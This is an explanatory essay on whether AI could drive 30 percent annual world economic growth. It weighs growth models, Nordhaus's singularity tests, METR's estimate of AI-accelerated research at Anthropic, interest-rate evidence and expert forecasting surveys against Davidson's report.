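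The estimates of past automation rates are the weakest part of the evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and estimate when machines had taken them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate in the private sector was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The paper is also preliminary. According to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical post from July, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, compared with 9.6 percent in the March version.

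That post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its author thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. The simulations suggest the speed of automation matters at least as much. Someone could accept an elasticity of 0.3 and still expect explosive growth if they thought AI would take over tasks much faster than computers did.

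The other open question is whether any essential work will always need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence can do all economically valuable work using computing power. If so, weak links stop mattering in the long run, because the economy automates every bottleneck and any work left exclusively to people isn't essential for growth. Output then rises in proportion to computing power and labor, so growth depends on how quickly computing power expands. Jones and Tonetti reject Restrepo's assumption in their cases with permanent human work, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

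### Research that gets harder

Bloom and colleagues used 80 years of American data to estimate a φ of −2.1 for the whole economy. For computer hardware, they found a φ of about 0.8, so each doubling of performance makes the next percentage gain only 15 percent harder. In a semi-endogenous model, increasing the number of researchers by 5 percent a year would sustain progress of about 1.6 percent a year in the whole economy and 25 percent a year in computer hardware.

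A φ of −2.1 is compatible with explosive growth if AI replaces workers throughout the economy, but not with lasting acceleration if it replaces only researchers. Aghion and colleagues call the obstacle "search limits" and describe it with two equations:

Y = A × L

dA/dt = A^φ × K

If the number of workers L is fixed and capital K stays in proportion to output, K is proportional to technology A, so A grows at a rate proportional to A^φ. With φ at −2.1, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by more than three quarters. An economy that began with 10 percent growth would grow at 2.3 percent after one doubling and 0.5 percent after two. Fully automated research would then end in slow growth because few good ideas would be left to find.

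Davidson first answers that growth would still rise temporarily while AI took over research, because research effort could increase very quickly. If φ is −2.1, a permanent thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about nine times better than it would otherwise have been. That is enough to sustain 30 percent annual growth for eight or nine years, if firms could adopt the new technology that fast.

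The answer he finds most convincing is that automated research would lead to automated production. Working out how to automate a task is a research problem, so AI systems doing research could invent the machines that replace workers in factories and services. Once machines produced everything, growth could accelerate whatever the value of φ. This assumes that ideas are the main obstacle to automating production. If the obstacle is building and installing machines, better research won't remove it as quickly.

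A calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu supports this answer, because it produces explosive growth without any technological progress. In their model, people invest part of output in AI workers and the rest in other capital. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output invested. From the price of computer hardware and an estimate of the computing power of the human brain, they put the cost at about $15,000. People would then need to invest about 20 percent of output, which is in line with past saving in Western countries. Long delays between investment and its results lower the growth rate only slightly. The calculation depends on AI software being as efficient as the brain, though, and the $15,000 pays for computing and electricity but not for a robot body. It is much more persuasive for office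 work than for construction.

Davidson's remaining answer is that φ may be above zero in computing, which is enough for explosive growth in his small model with a separate technology for building AI systems. Besides the estimate of 0.8 for hardware, he cites data that imply a φ of 0.85 for machine learning software. But these high values matter for GWP only if AI can turn the extra computing power into labor. Hardware has improved enormously for decades without causing explosive growth, because computers couldn't do most of the work in the economy.

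### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence on part of this loop. It examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff there for eleven weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

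Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it considered this very uncertain.

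Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

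Doubling the pace of progress seems to have required a far larger increase in researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that increase in three steps:

1. AI models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
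2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. If these numbers are right, both objections already apply inside an AI company. Making researchers ten times faster only doubles progress, because experiments still take time and new ideas get harder to find. But progress still doubled, so neither objection has yet prevented acceleration in this field.

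How much AI contributed to the acceleration is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to below 50 percent. This matters for growth forecasts because a feedback loop that needs more computing power at every step can run only as fast as people or machines can build chips and power stations.

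It is also hard to tell how complementary the tasks within research are. Kwa analyzed an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output, though others at METR dispute the conclusions. In that analysis, coding must have become at least 23 times faster to produce the rise if coding and researchers' other work are strong complements, but only about four times faster if one can replace the other almost perfectly.

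METR's estimate is good evidence for the part of Davidson's argument about AI software, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, where φ appears to be far lower. AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, while other fields often depend on physical experiments that take time however fast the researchers think.

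## Signs of acceleration in recent economic data

If the world economy were heading for 30 percent annual growth, a critic could expect some large part of it to be growing very fast already. Manufacturing, for example, grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected GDP. In 2021, no sector big enough to dominate the economy was growing at close to 30 percent a year.

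Davidson found this objection partly convincing. He agreed that signs should appear in particular sectors before they show up in any country's GDP, but he didn't know how long before, or what they would look like. His best candidate for an early sign was machine learning. One forecast had the market for deep learning, its most successful branch, growing by an average of 42 percent a year between 2017 and 2023. Davidson acknowledged that most small markets that grow this fast never affect the whole economy. Machine learning might be an exception because almost every industry can use it and it could eventually automate a great deal of mental work.

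### Nordhaus's seven tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for early signs of acceleration in US data up to about 2014. In his growth model, growth accelerates only if the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs is above 1. Spending patterns provide indirect evidence about this elasticity. If computers get 10 percent cheaper each year and the elasticity is 1.25, buyers increase their purchases enough that computers' share of spending grows by about 2.5 percent a year. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks even though people buy more computers.

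Nordhaus applied one test to consumers and six to production:

| Measure | If acceleration is coming | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts toward goods with falling prices | Shifted slightly away from them | Negative |
| Productivity growth | Rises | TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100% | Rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
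| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises rapidly | Fell 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises toward 100% | Rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Real wages | Grow faster | Grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

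Even the two positive results suggest that the acceleration is far off. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. If that share kept rising at its early-2000s pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to make up about 80 percent of all capital.

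The count of five to two makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Several of the negative tests depend on price indexes, which can miss improvements in quality. The two positive results came from the share tests, which Nordhaus thought were perhaps the most useful because they largely avoid this problem. But he counted all income except workers' pay as capital's share, so higher rents or profits would also raise it. He wasn't sure that information technology had caused the increase.

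Extending past trends in a straight line is a bigger weakness. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, quality-adjusted capital must grow 7,776-fold relative to labor if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2. If quality-adjusted capital grew by 15 percent a year and labor stayed constant, this would take 64 years at the lower elasticity and 26 at the higher one. Data from before AI could replace workers can't be used to estimate how quickly capital's share would rise once it could.

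Davidson concluded that the tests lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the world's growth rate is 3 percent in 2026 and rises by a constant proportion each year. Reaching 30 percent in 2040 would require growth of about 5.8 percent by 2030, which would be hard to miss, while reaching it in 2100 would require only 3.4 percent by 2030, which is well within normal variation. Growth might also jump if AI that can replace workers arrived suddenly, in which case past data would give little warning.

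### Why the statistics may lag

Davidson also cites the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued in 2017 that the economic effects of a new technology can lag decades behind its most advanced uses. Companies have to reorganize their work before they benefit from the technology, and economic statistics record this work poorly. If a company with 100 employees moves ten from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI, output falls by about a tenth while hours stay the same. Measured productivity therefore falls, even though the company is building something valuable. Once the redesign is finished, output rises without any recorded investment to explain it. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

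*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems specific to AI. A company that buys servers adds to its recorded capital, but one that rents the same computing power from a cloud provider records an ordinary expense. AI capital therefore looks more concentrated in technology companies than its use is. Official price indexes also miss much of the improvement in AI services, so they understate how quickly AI is getting cheaper.

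Nordhaus had argued that such errors were too small to hide an acceleration. Businesses bought 77 percent of information technology in 2002, and any benefit to them should show up in the measured output of their own industries. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus estimated in his working paper that if the statistics understated productivity growth in these products by ten percentage points a year, they would understate productivity growth in the whole economy by 0.025 points. But 2.5 percent of ten points is 0.25 points, ten times his figure. An error that large could hide the start of an acceleration, but not anything close to explosive growth.

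The lag also makes the objection harder to test, because a believer can always say the benefits are still to come. Brynjolfsson has made the idea more testable by saying the benefits have begun to arrive. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he estimated US productivity growth at about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average, and attributed the increase to the rising part of the J-curve. The article also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. His estimate relied on GDP growth of 3.7 percent, but figures in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, show that growth fell to an annual rate of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

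### The same measures in 2026

Brynjolfsson's research group now updates a version of Nordhaus's tests. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The group saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The indicators for growth in output, TFP and labor productivity were all neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, which closely match the two tests that Nordhaus's data passed.

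The researchers fit a trend to each series up to 2019, simulate how the series would have behaved if the trend had stopped in 2010, and give a strong rating if recent values exceed 95 percent of the simulations. A series can therefore get a strong rating just by continuing its earlier trend, and the researchers describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. They left out capital per unit of output because AI might let each machine produce more and so lower the ratio. For the same reason, Nordhaus's negative result for that ratio, one of his five, is less informative.

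The latest official figures look stronger. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020.

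Quarterly rates are volatile, however. The productivity figure was 3.6 percent in the preliminary estimate. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP*, cites an estimate that GDP growth would slow to 2.9 percent in the following quarter. Longer comparisons are more useful:

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% |
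| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak period but is only slightly above its long-run average. Real hourly pay rose by just 0.7 percent over the latest year, so the wage test is still negative. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.3 percent for capital and profits. If the latter share kept rising by 0.47 points a year, the pace in Nordhaus's projection, it would reach 80 percent in the late 2090s, so twelve more years of data have barely changed his projected date.

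These figures cover only the United States, which accounts for roughly a quarter of world output at market prices. Two extra percentage points of American growth would therefore add only about half a point to GWP growth.

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

One part of the economy is now growing by more than 30 percent a year. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in that quarter, according to the first official estimate. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter), the five largest US technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts put the 2026 total at roughly double that. They spent $155 billion in 2022, so their spending grew by about 35 percent a year between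 2022 and 2025.

This answers the claim that nothing in the economy is growing fast enough, but it is growth in building AI, which is different from growth in what people produce with it. A new data center adds to GDP while workers are building it, whether or not anyone ever finds a profitable use for it. Three things also limit how much the construction boom can add to growth:

- **Imports.** If a data center costs $10 billion and $6 billion of that pays for imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $4 billion. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that a surge in such imports held back growth in the third quarter.
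- **Competition for resources.** Home building fell by 3.3 percent. Rainey says that data centers squeezed it out, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates.
- **The need to keep rising.** If AI investment goes from 1 to 2 percent of GDP, it adds about a point to growth that year. If it then stays at 2 percent, it adds almost nothing.

The five companies' spending for 2026 would equal a little over 2 percent of US GDP. If it doubled every year, it would exceed GDP within six years, so the current pace can last only if AI makes the economy much larger. Wachter and Wachter point out that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investment. In their model, the investment projected through 2027 makes sense if companies see a chance of a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

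However, the investment could pay off without explosive growth. If equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, spending $760 billion every year requires gross profits of about $1 trillion a year. That is huge for one industry but only around 3 percent of US GDP. The spending is good evidence that companies expect AI to be very valuable, but much weaker evidence for 30 percent annual growth across the whole economy.

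Using AI should raise productivity in the industries that buy it, but so far much of the gain is in the industries that make software. According to Bontadini and colleagues, these industries account for about 6 percent of the US economy outside farming but more than 40 percent of the acceleration in TFP growth since 2017. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity (Fortune 2026). In manufacturing, by contrast, output per hour fell 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

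Limited use may explain part of this difference. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI's share of total work hours rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. If AI made those hours 30 percent more productive, the increase in use would have raised output by about half a percent. Use has probably grown since then, and work that AI systems do by themselves isn't easily counted in human hours. Still, a gain of this size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

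*US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that the productivity surge could explain why the economy added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter despite strong growth. AI replacing workers could lead to strong growth with few new jobs, but so could many other changes that let companies produce more without hiring.

### What interest rates imply

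Financial markets offer a different kind of test because investors' expectations affect prices long before the expected events happen. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so high rates could reflect either expectation.

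A standard formula for the real interest rate shows how large the effect could be:

r = i + θ × g + x

Here i is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, θ is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer, and x is the yearly risk of extinction. With i at 1 percent, θ at 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent. If people were certain of 30 percent growth, the rate would be 31 percent.

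Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They developed the theory further in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

The test is much less sensitive to moderate probabilities. Suppose investors see a 30 percent chance that a bond's payment will be almost worthless to them in 30 years, because they will be either extremely rich or dead. They would pay about 30 percent less for the bond, and spreading that discount over 30 years raises its interest rate by only 1.2 percentage points a year:

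| Chance that the payment is almost worthless in 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors didn't share the most confident forecasts. They also conflict with Cotra's estimate of a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, but barely with Davidson's best guess of about 30 percent, because his covers the whole period to 2100. Aging populations and government borrowing can change long-term rates by a percentage point or more, which would hide any small effect of AI.

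Economists also disagree about whether faster growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI only gave people more of what they already have, an extra dollar would be worth less in the future. But if it also led to new goods, such as cures for diseases that are untreatable today, a future dollar might be worth more, and people would have a reason to save.

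Nordhaus's equations imply that real interest rates would rise as growth accelerated, although he wrote that they would fall to zero. In his model, the return on investment rises with output per unit of capital, so borrowers would be willing to pay more for loans.

Expectations about who will benefit from AI could also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a scenario in which AI transfers workers' income to the people who control AI systems, and households that are wealthier when AI arrives control more of those systems. Households compete to own capital beforehand, even at low returns, so loans have to pay much more to attract them. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. Rates that high would be easy to notice, so their absence is evidence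 that investors aren't acting on such expectations, at least not for AI arriving in the next few years.

As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds as mild evidence of a transformation, because the rate was high but not clearly outside its historical range. Expectations of rapid growth could explain the high rate, but so could the AI construction boom, because companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars compete with other borrowers for savings.

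## What economists and forecasters expect

Economists' long-run forecasts make explosive growth look even less likely than bond prices do. The most comprehensive survey that Davidson found is *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018). A panel of economists nominated the experts surveyed, partly for their contributions to research on growth. Each expert gave 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for the average annual growth of world income per person from 2010 to 2100.

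The combined answers fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.06 percent and a standard deviation of 1.12, which gives an 80 percent range of about 0.6 to 3.5 percent. No expert saw more than a 10 percent chance that growth would average above 6 percent. At 2.06 percent a year, average income in 2100 would be about six times its 2010 level.

Individual experts disagreed more than the average suggests. *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen 2015) presented interim results from the first 11 experts. One expert's estimates centered on 0.6 percent and another's on 4.3 percent. A third gave a range so narrow that the fitted curve implies 80 percent confidence in growth between 2.1 and 2.6 percent for 90 years. That confidence is hard to justify, because the standard deviation of century-long growth rates over the last millennium was 1.5 percentage points by Christensen's figures.

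### Do the survey's flaws explain the gap?

Davidson considered these answers the standard story's most compelling evidence against explosive growth, but he had three reservations. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specializing in it. They saw growth data only for 1900 to 2000, with no mention of earlier acceleration or of AI. And nobody asked them about outcomes they thought less than 10 percent likely.

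The survey's use of averages could also obscure explosive growth late in the century. If income per person grew by 2 percent a year until 2090 and then by 30 percent a year for a decade, its average growth from 2010 to 2100 would be only 4.8 percent. An expert could therefore expect explosive growth at the end of the century without giving an unusual answer. If the 30 percent growth began in 2060 instead, the average would be 13.6 percent, which would be much easier to notice.

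Because the experts weren't asked about unlikely outcomes, they could have seen a 5 percent chance of explosive growth without their answers showing it, but probably not a 30 percent chance. An expert who put the chance at 30 percent would have given a 90th percentile growth forecast above 6 percent, unless they thought explosive growth, if it happened, would probably come after about 2085. The experts' modest expertise doesn't explain their low forecasts either, because people who know they aren't specialists should give wider ranges.

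Overconfidence probably made the ranges too narrow, even though the survey included a warning about it and three practice questions. But even if the standard deviation were doubled, explosive growth in 2060 would still be five standard deviations from the mean. The experts could be badly wrong about explosive growth only if they overlooked a way for it to happen, so Davidson's most important reservation is that the survey didn't prompt them to consider AI.

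### Forecasts that rule out acceleration in advance

The experts could also draw on two kinds of formal forecast, both of which almost exclude 30 percent growth by design. One is low-frequency forecasting, a statistical method that filters out business cycles to find longer trends. The versions that Davidson examined use the equation

g = μ + u

where g is the growth of income per person in a given period, μ is a constant and u is a fluctuation that averages zero in the long run. Growth can stay above or below μ for decades, but it always tends back toward it.

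This equation can't represent growth that keeps speeding up. A forecaster who fitted it to three equally long periods with growth of 0.03, 0.3 and 3 percent would estimate μ at about 1.1 percent and predict that growth would fall back toward that level. The equation allows explosive growth only if μ has been very high all along and u happens to have canceled it out since 1900.

Christensen and colleagues applied the method to a single series for world income per person. In 2019, Ulrich Müller and colleagues applied a more complex version to many countries, allowing poorer countries to catch up with richer ones. Both forecasts put average growth to 2100 at about 2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so growth of 30 percent would be more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. That distance mostly reflects the choice of equation. Davidson suggests adding a parameter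 that lets growth accelerate, as in Roodman's model. He suspects that data from after 1900 would still make explosive growth unlikely, but much less so.

The other kind of forecast uses a growth model with exogenous technology, so the modeler's assumption about technology determines long-run growth. In a Cobb-Douglas model where capital's exponent is 0.4, TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year eventually produces 2 percent growth in income per person. To get 30 percent growth, the modeler would have to assume TFP growth of about 17 percent. Most modelers instead assume a rate close to the recent average, and they usually forecast that income per person will grow by 1 to 3 percent a year.

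These forecasters rarely give probabilities. They show uncertainty by comparing scenarios, such as faster or slower catch-up by poor countries, but frontier technology advances steadily in nearly all of them. Davidson found a few exceptions, including a 2012 model by Jean Fouré and colleagues in which more university education speeds up frontier technology. Even there, the speedup is moderate and limited because the modelers estimated it from post-1900 data.

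Newer projections are no more optimistic. Liu and McKibbin (2025) reviewed long-term projections of world income per person and found that they generally show growth continuing to slow. The reasons include aging populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. The projections are similar for rich countries but differ considerably for poorer ones.

Assuming a constant long-run growth rate is reasonable for a forecast of the next 20 years, but not for testing whether growth could speed up by 2100. The experts were free to consider whether growth might depart from past trends, so their answers are more informative than the formal forecasts. But if they based those answers mainly on the same methods and data, the agreement among all three is only slightly stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

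### A direct question about very fast growth

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-run questions). Participants worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade others. They stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

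One question was whether GWP would, in any year before 2100, exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15 percent. Comparing it with the previous peak excludes a rebound from a depression. The median superforecaster put the chance at 2.75 percent and the median expert at 19 percent. Growth of 30 percent must be less likely than growth of 15 percent, so the superforecasters were far more skeptical than Davidson even when asked explicitly about very fast growth. The experts were not, since their answer would be compatible with his claim of a more than 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth if they thought that growth of 15 percent would probably rise to 30.

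The institute repeated the question in a follow-up survey, which had no incentives for accuracy. It also asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined by the same 15 percent threshold. The median answers were:

| Group | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% in any year by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts among them (23) | 15% | 5% |

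These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who sees a 15 percent chance of such growth by 2070 should see at least a 15 percent chance by 2100. Naming AI most likely led people to think about the technology instead of the growth threshold. That supports Davidson's concern about prompts, but it also suggests that many people hadn't connected their views on AI with their views on growth. Because the answers can triple with the wording, they are weak evidence for any particular probability.

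### Forecasts for a world with rapid AI progress

A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about how it would affect the economy. With funding from Open Philanthropy, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average and received background information and historical data, which made the survey much more careful than an ordinary opinion poll.

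Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms all freelance software engineers, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its use.

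The respondents forecast average annual growth of US GDP over five-year periods. These are the median forecasts, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in parentheses:

| Group | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |
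| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their overall growth forecast of 2.5 percent was still well above the two official-style projections of 1.3 and 1.6 percent that Karger and colleagues found for the late 2040s. But even assuming rapid progress, the median economist forecast growth only one percentage point higher.

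The survey has some of the same limitations as the older one. It covers only the United States, which can't grow faster by catching up with richer countries, and it ends in 2050. It also has no questions about outcomes with less than a 10 percent chance. When Karger and colleagues pooled the answers into a single distribution, they capped growth at 10 percent so that extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the measured spread. Some AI experts forecast growth well above the cap. The results therefore show what a typical respondent expects much better than they show how many take 30 percent growth seriously.

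The economists who took part were also younger and less cited than those invited, who included Nobel laureates. Only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and continent, which made little difference.

### Why economists expect so little from such capable AI

The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven adoption. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, they pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and the years needed to build power plants, data centers and robot factories. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts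 for 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030. It is less convincing for the late 2040s, when AI that could do most tasks as cheaply as people would have existed for 15 years or more. Electrification took decades partly because people had to redesign every factory, and AI this capable could do much of that work. The economists may still be right if the remaining tasks, which AI couldn't do as cheaply as people, hold back growth.

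The economists' employment forecasts suggest that they weren't imagining an economy run by machines. Karger and colleagues report that the median economist expected 55 percent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 under rapid AI progress, down from about 62 percent today. More than half of the labor force would be in care and service jobs. In Davidson's AI robot scenario, machines could do all of those jobs more cheaply. The forecasts are therefore strong evidence that economists doubt rapid AI progress would lead to this scenario, but much weaker evidence that they would reject explosive growth if it did.

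Karger and colleagues also tested whether disagreement about growth comes mostly from different expectations about AI, as the economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025. About 80 percent of the variation in economists' GDP forecasts for 2050 reflected each person's own uncertainty. Another 19 percent came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

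The last figure is so small partly because someone who thinks rapid AI progress would add just one percentage point to growth will forecast similar growth whether they put the chance of rapid progress at 5 or 30 percent. Respondents may also have pictured different levels of AI within the same scenario. Still, the result shows that these economists would not forecast explosive growth just because they were convinced that highly capable AI was coming.

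Forecasts were somewhat higher in the Forecasting Research Institute's newest survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which was conducted between June 16 and July 7, 2026. Its panel included computer scientists and AI company staff as well as economists. The median expert expected that, under rapid AI progress, advanced economies would grow 5 percent in 2050, compared with a recent trend of about 2 percent, and developing economies would grow close to 6 percent. The forecast for advanced economies was probably higher more because of who was on the panel than because experts had changed their minds, since AI experts had forecast a similar 5.3 percent for the United States a few months earlier.

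The median expert also gave a 10 percent chance of at least 10 percent growth in advanced economies under rapid progress. Multiplying that by the economists' 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives about 1.4 percent. This is a rough lower estimate of the chance of double-digit growth in 2050, because AI could also make the same progress after 2030. It is still far below the probabilities that Davidson considered plausible for the whole century.

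The 2018 survey didn't ask about AI, but that can't account for most of the gap between Davidson and the economists. Asking about AI raises the typical forecast by only one to three percentage points. Respondents then consider growth of 7 to 10 percent a serious possibility, but growth of 30 percent remains far outside most of their ranges. Davidson and the economists disagree mainly about whether very capable AI would replace workers across the whole economy, and how quickly businesses could build and use enough of it.

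## Benjamin Jones's review and Davidson's reply

Several economists reviewed Davidson's report, and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University wrote the fullest dissent. The report built partly on a model from his 2017 paper on automation and bottlenecks, written with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. He praised the report's balance and its clear account of feedback loops, but he thought 30 percent growth "very unlikely", and much less likely than Davidson did.

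Jones declined to give a probability, so the size of the disagreement is unclear. "Very unlikely" could mean 5 percent, which isn't far from Davidson's floor of 10 percent, or one in a thousand.

### Is there a precedent for a tenfold rise?

The simplest objection to explosive growth is that nothing like it has ever happened. Even China, which could copy technology from richer countries, never sustained growth above 10 percent. Davidson found this objection natural but unconvincing, because the same reasoning would have failed in the past. He argued that someone in 1750 who trusted the historical range would have ruled out growth of 3 percent, and someone in 5000 BCE would have ruled out 0.3 percent.

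The rule failed those two times in about 7,000 years and worked most of the rest of the time. A narrower rule, that growth does not rise tenfold within 80 years, has never failed, and growth of 30 percent by 2100 would break it. Davidson acknowledges that the rise from 0.3 to 3 percent took more than 150 years. He answers that the rise before that took about 6,000 years, so past durations overstate how long the next one will take. Two intervals are weak evidence for a pattern, but they make it hard to defend a near-zero probability of 30 percent growth by 2100.

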